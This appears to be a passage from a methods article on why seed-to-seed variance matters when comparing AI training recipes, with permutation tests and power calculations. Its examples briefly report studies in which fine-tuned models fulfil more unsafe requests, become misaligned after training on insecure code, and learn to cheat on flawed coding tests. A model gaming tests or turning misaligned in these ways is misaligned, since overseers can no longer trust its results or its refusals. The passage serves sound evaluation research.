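The result covers randomised adaptive experiments with known assignment probabilities, not logs in which users chose the model or a router kept learning without recording its probabilities. An estimated assignment model can include the date but generally can't reconstruct how the router responded to each earlier outcome.

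### A million conversations can be one training run

When the configurations are training recipes, even a perfect analysis of the log may rank the trained models rather than the recipes. A number called the seed controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the data and the starting values, so the same recipe can produce different models. A million conversations with one trained model give a precise estimate for that model, but it is only one result of its recipe.

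Suppose the harm rates of models trained with the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With a million conversations from one model and a harm rate of 4%, the sampling error is about 0.02 points. But the standard error for the recipe's average is still about one point, and for the difference between two recipes it is about 1.4. Four runs per recipe, with 250,000 conversations each, would halve both standard errors. A log with a single run per recipe contains no information about how much runs vary, but it is enough if the company only wants to choose between two models it has already trained.

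Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in safety behaviour in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed, and tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across the five versions. If the five models had been identical, randomness in their answers would have produced an average range of at most about five percentage points.

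Results for larger models also vary between seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and tested them for misalignment on unrelated prompts. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. If each model had been run once, the conclusion about those three would have depended on which seed was used.

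A statistically significant result from a single run is not enough to rank configurations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how far behaviour depended on the model's reasoning. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but the direction of the effect differed between runs.

The analyst should therefore reduce each run to one adjusted estimate, then compare those estimates between recipes. Checkpoints saved during a run are repeated measurements of that run, not additional runs, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them that way.

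Jose and Stastny (2026) compared recipes this way in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with flawed tests until it learned to cheat. In one recipe, they first trained the model on synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable, to try to keep the cheating from leading to wider misalignment. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without them had scores from 0.25 to 0.36, so the documents appear to have increased misalignment.

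Their permutation test compares the actual split of nine scores into groups of four and five with all 126 possible splits. Only the actual split gave a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest value possible with groups of these sizes, so more test prompts could not have lowered it. With three runs per recipe, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Comparing all ten pairs of five recipes with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes at least six runs of each recipe, or 30 in total. A t-test can reach smaller p-values with fewer runs, but it assumes that the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution.

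It is hard to plan how many runs are needed, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran one recipe three times and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points in the models' average score, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference takes roughly a dozen runs per recipe if the standard deviation is 4.4 points, but nearly 500 if it is 27.7.
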